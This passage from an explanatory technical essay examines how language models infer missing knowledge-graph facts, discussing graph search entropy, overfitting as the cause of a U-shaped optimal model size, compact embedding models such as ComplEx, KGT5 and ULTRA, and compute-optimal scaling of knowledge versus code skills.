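The result for triples is the most direct evidence so far that training on more facts can help a model infer missing ones. The test facts always followed from the training data, so the models didn't need the extra triples as premises. The extra triples probably helped by giving the models more examples of each rule.

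However, the number of training steps stayed at 10,000, so each triple appeared about 1,024 times in training with 10,000 triples, but about 102 times with 100,000. Some of the improvement may come from less repetition, and a comparison with equal numbers of passes would separate that effect from the effect of more triples.

More facts did not help when they came with more entities. In the experiment on triples, the number of entities stayed at 10,000, so the average number of triples per entity rose from one to ten. In the experiment on entities, that average stayed at ten. The number of triples rose tenfold in both, but inference improved only in the first. Inference seems to depend on how much a model learns about each entity, so completing the entries of a knowledge base should help more than adding new entries.

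The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm from new entities, because the loss also rises when there are more possible answers. A model that gives every entity equal probability has a loss of 6.9 (ln 1,000) with 1,000 entities and 9.2 (ln 10,000) with 10,000. The graphs in this experiment also had only ten relations and five rules, and Wang and colleagues think this made it harder to tell real rules from coincidences.

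They give the same explanation for the effect of adding relations. None of the rules needed for the test used the additional relations, yet adding them improved inference. With only ten relations, many pairs will occur together by chance, and a model may learn a pattern that no rule produced. Such coincidences are rarer when there are more relations.

Derivable facts are in principle the most useful kind, because with each one the model sees a conclusion alongside its premises. Raising their ratio from 0.1 helped, but only up to a point. The highest ratio, 0.9, was still far below the 7.2 of the grokking experiment, which also used weight decay and trained for many more passes. The larger models might have improved again with more derivable facts and much longer training, but this experiment did not test that combination.

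### Graph search entropy

The best model size rose with the number of triples, relations and entities, so Wang and colleagues looked for a single measure of a graph's complexity that would predict it. They imagine a walk that starts at one entity and keeps following links at random. The more unpredictable the walk, the more complex the graph. Their measure, graph search entropy, is

H(G) = Nₑ (log₂ λ + Hʳ),

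where Nₑ is the number of entities. The term log₂ λ measures the uncertainty about which entity comes next. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities link to which, and it gives the rate at which the number of possible paths grows with each step. The other term measures the uncertainty about which relation the walk follows:

Hʳ = −Σᵢ ρᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ log₂ Sᵢⱼ,

where ρᵢ is the share of time the walk spends at entity i, and Sᵢⱼ is the probability that the next link from there has relation j.

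Take a graph of four entities, each with a link to the other three. Two of the three links have the relation "friend" and one has the relation "colleague". The walk always has three possible next steps, so λ = 3 and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The probabilities of the two relations are ⅔ and ⅓, which gives

Hʳ = −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓) = 0.92 bits.

The total is 4 × (1.58 + 0.92), or about 10 bits.

A line fitted across the artificial graphs shows the best model size rising by about 124 parameters for each additional bit. At that rate, the four-entity graph would account for about 1,240 parameters, though a real model would also need some minimum size to work.

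Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can reliably reason over only 0.008 bits of information per parameter (1 bit divided by 124 parameters). That is far less than the 2 bits per parameter that models could store in the experiments with invented biographies. Wang and colleagues say the gap exists because reasoning is harder than memorising and because the two figures measure different kinds of information.

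The difference in what they measure may explain most of the gap. Suppose each of 10,000 entities has ten outgoing links and then gains ten more. Leaving relations aside, λ doubles from 10 to 20, which adds 1 bit per entity, or 10,000 bits of graph search entropy. At 124 parameters per bit, the best model size rises by 1.24 million parameters. The new links also add 100,000 facts to store. Choosing one of 10,000 objects takes 13.3 bits, so these facts contain up to 1.33 million bits. Dividing each total by the 1.24 million added parameters gives 0.008 bits per parameter for graph search entropy and about 1.1 for storage.

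The line fits the artificial graphs fairly well: graph search entropy accounts for 85% of the variation in the best size (R² = 0.85). But the formula for graph search entropy multiplies by the number of entities, so a simpler measure, such as the number of entities or triples, might fit about as well. FB15K-237, a real graph, landed close to the line, which is encouraging, but one real graph is a small test.

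The ICML version also offers a proof that the best size grows in proportion to graph search entropy. It assumes that entities with random identifiers share no information, so the model in the proof has a separate set of numbers for each entity. Real names carry shared information, as the companies in Zhangjiajie showed. The proof concerns the smallest sufficient model, so it doesn't explain why larger ones would do worse.

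Applied to Wikidata, the line would not explain why LLaMA-2 did worse than T5. The training data had 10.5 million entities. For the best size to be as small as T5-large, each entity could contribute only about 0.6 bits, less than the one bit needed to choose between two equally likely links. That seems too low for a graph with more than four triples per entity. The line also comes from graphs with at most 100,000 triples and models without any earlier training, so it is a poor basis for predictions about Wikidata. Wang and colleagues write that their results do not apply directly to models trained on ordinary text.

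### Overfitting as an explanation

The U-shape may be due to overfitting more than to anything specific to reasoning. A model overfits when it adapts to accidental details of its training data and therefore does worse on new data. This is a known risk for large models that see the same data many times, even when that data is ordinary text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how this danger grows. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes through web text. The simplest of their formulas for the loss on new text is

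L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U the amount of unique text and R the number of passes after the first. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The next two terms are the costs of having too small a model and too little training. The last is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with the size of the model and the number of repetitions, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the data.

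Only two of these terms depend on the size of the model. One falls as N rises and the other increases, so their sum is U-shaped. Setting its slope to zero gives the best size:

N* = (αAU / (PR))^(1/(1 + α)).

The best size therefore rises with the amount of unique data and falls with the number of repetitions. Wang and colleagues found both effects in their graphs. In their experiment on triples, the largest training set had ten times as many triples as the smallest and about a tenth as many repetitions. The formula has no term for rules or reasoning. With α = 0.34, a standard estimate for ordinary text, it predicts that the best size for the largest set would be about 31 times the best size for the smallest.

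The formula matches the graph experiment only qualitatively. It describes web text and at most 16 passes over the data, and it predicts that the best model size should keep falling with more repetition, whereas in the experiment it stopped falling after 4,000 steps. Still, overfitting explains the general shape of the results without assuming any special conflict between memorising facts and combining them.

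It also suggests stronger weight decay as a remedy. Wang and colleagues used none. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the overfitting penalty fell by about 70%. According to the formula, that reduction alone would make the best model size about two and a half times as large.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went further and made the harm from size disappear. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though they had tuned the number of passes and the learning rate for each size. They then tuned weight decay as well. The best setting for the larger models was 3.2, over 30 times the usual value, and the loss now fell steadily with size:

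L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions of parameters. This gives a loss of about 3.78 for 150 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion.

Lovelace and colleagues found that training a larger model for fewer passes is another way to benefit from its size. They trained two models on 500 million tokens, using the same amount of computation for each. The model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes, had a perplexity of 20.4, while the model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, had a perplexity of 17.7. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. This agrees with the finding that larger models can do well on graphs if training stops early.

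These results concern ordinary text, but models built for knowledge graphs also seem to overfit. *Rethinking Generalization in Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2025) reports that penalties against overfitting improved results by 5–14% in most cases on FB15K-237 and another small graph, and by less on a graph with over a million triples. Repeating the experiment by Wang and colleagues with tuned weight decay would show whether the U-shape remains. Until then, the U-shape is better evidence about how they trained their models than about a general limit on large models.

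### Compact models for completing graphs

Researchers were inferring missing triples long before they used language models for the purpose. The standard approach gives every entity and relation an embedding, a short list of numbers that the model learns from the known triples. Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018), in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*, describe a simple version that scores a triple by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results:

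score(s, r, o) = Σₖ aₖ(s) · bₖ(r) · cₖ(o),

where a, b and c are the embeddings of the subject, relation and object.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers: (2, 0) for Astrid Lindgren, (1, 1) for the relation "native language", (3, 0) for Swedish and (0, 3) for Italian. The score for Swedish is 2 × 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 × 0 = 6, and the score for Italian is 2 × 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 × 3 = 0. Swedish can score higher even if the training data never mentions Lindgren's language. Her birthplace and citizenship can push her first number up, since other Swedes also have a high first number, and a higher first number raises the score for Swedish.

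This works because the model has too few parameters to treat every triple separately. A graph with 15,000 entities and 1,300 relations has about 290 billion possible triples. With 100 numbers per embedding, the model has only 3.1 million parameters to score them, so facts have to share parameters.

Even a compact model needs training data in a suitable form. Lacroix and colleagues added the reverse of every triple as a new relation. A program could do the same with a language model's training data to avoid the reversal curse. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. If the right answer comes first, second and fourth on three questions, MRR is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3, or 0.58. On a benchmark from Freebase, the reversed triples raised the simple model's MRR from 0.40 to 0.86.

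On FB15K-237, the graph that Wang and colleagues used, *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020) found no clear correlation between the size of an embedding model and its performance. Tiny models did about as well as larger ones.

The most relevant comparison for language models is in *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla, 2022), which compares KGT5 with ComplEx, an embedding model ten times as large. KGT5 has the same architecture as the smallest T5 but was trained from scratch on 21 million Wikidata triples about 4.8 million entities.

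| Model | Parameters | MRR on training facts | MRR on missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 614 million | 0.721 | 0.308 |
| KGT5 | 60 million | 0.304 | 0.300 |

ComplEx was far better than KGT5 at recalling the facts it had seen but hardly better at inferring missing ones. KGT5 scored almost the same on both, so it seems to have answered most questions from general patterns, even about facts it had seen. Saxena and colleagues suggest that it was too small to memorise the data. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold only about a quarter of the information in the objects of 21 million triples.

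Names may account for part of KGT5's success. It takes entity names as input, while ComplEx identifies each entity only by a number. In a larger Wikidata graph, Saxena and colleagues noticed many test facts that a model could copy from a name, such as Giovanni Bensi's family name. KGT5's advantage in size therefore comes partly from the extra information in names, which the random identifiers used by Wang and colleagues would have removed.

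Comparing versions of ComplEx with each other avoids this problem, and the larger versions did better. MRR on missing facts was 0.201 with 67 million parameters, 0.239 with 125 million and 0.308 with 614 million, so small size is not an advantage in itself. KGT5 also fell behind other methods on some graphs with fewer than 150,000 entities, perhaps because models of its type need a lot of data.

Combining the two models worked better than using either alone. Saxena and colleagues used KGT5 for questions with no known answer in the training data, about 42% of the total, and ComplEx for the rest, which raised MRR to 0.336. ComplEx did better on questions with several correct answers, some of them already known.

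A model can be smaller still if it does not have to store the facts. Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, built ULTRA, which has 177,000 parameters and takes the facts from the graph when it answers a question. It represents each relation by how it connects to others, for instance whether the objects of one relation are the subjects of another. It then starts from the subject of the question, passes information along the links and scores each entity as a possible answer. Because this method does not depend on particular names or numbers, ULTRA can work on graphs it was not trained on.

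After training on three graphs, ULTRA averaged an MRR of 0.366 on 54 others. Separate copies trained on each of those 54 averaged 0.393, so most of what ULTRA had learned carried over. It was weaker on the larger graphs, where it averaged 0.312 and the best published systems averaged 0.348. In preliminary attempts, increasing its size beyond 200,000 parameters did not significantly improve its results.

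ULTRA shows that general patterns can take up few parameters when the facts are stored outside the model. A language model trained on triples has to store both the patterns and the facts in its parameters. It also has to retrieve facts in the right order, which ULTRA does not, so we cannot infer from ULTRA's size how large a language model needs to be.

Small specialised models no longer lead the field on their own. *ReaLM* (2025) reports that recent methods based on large language models do noticeably better than traditional embedding methods on FB15K-237. Its own system gives a language model what an embedding model has learned about the graph.

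### Knowledge, code and a fixed budget

Much larger experiments also suggest that storing facts and reasoning make different demands on a model. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary text and code. At each of nine compute budgets, they looked for the model size that did best on knowledge questions and the size that did best on programming tasks, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

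In every data set examined, larger models trained on less data did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more data did better on code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits the idea that much of a fact is arbitrary.

The mixture of training data could have produced this result, since it contained 58% knowledge-rich documents and only 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of knowledge-rich documents from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. A larger share of either kind raised the best model size for that skill. When the shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code, although they could check this only at the smallest budget.

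Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because programming also requires knowledge. Tests in many programming languages, including rare ones, seemed to favour larger models than tests in Python alone did. The models may have had to memorise details of the rarer languages much as they memorise facts.

The fixed budget also limits what we can conclude about size from these results. The computation for training is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, but one with 200 million on only 5 billion. A larger model can therefore do worse on code simply because it was trained on half as much data. Wang and colleagues trained every size on the same triples for the same number of steps, so their larger models did not get less data.
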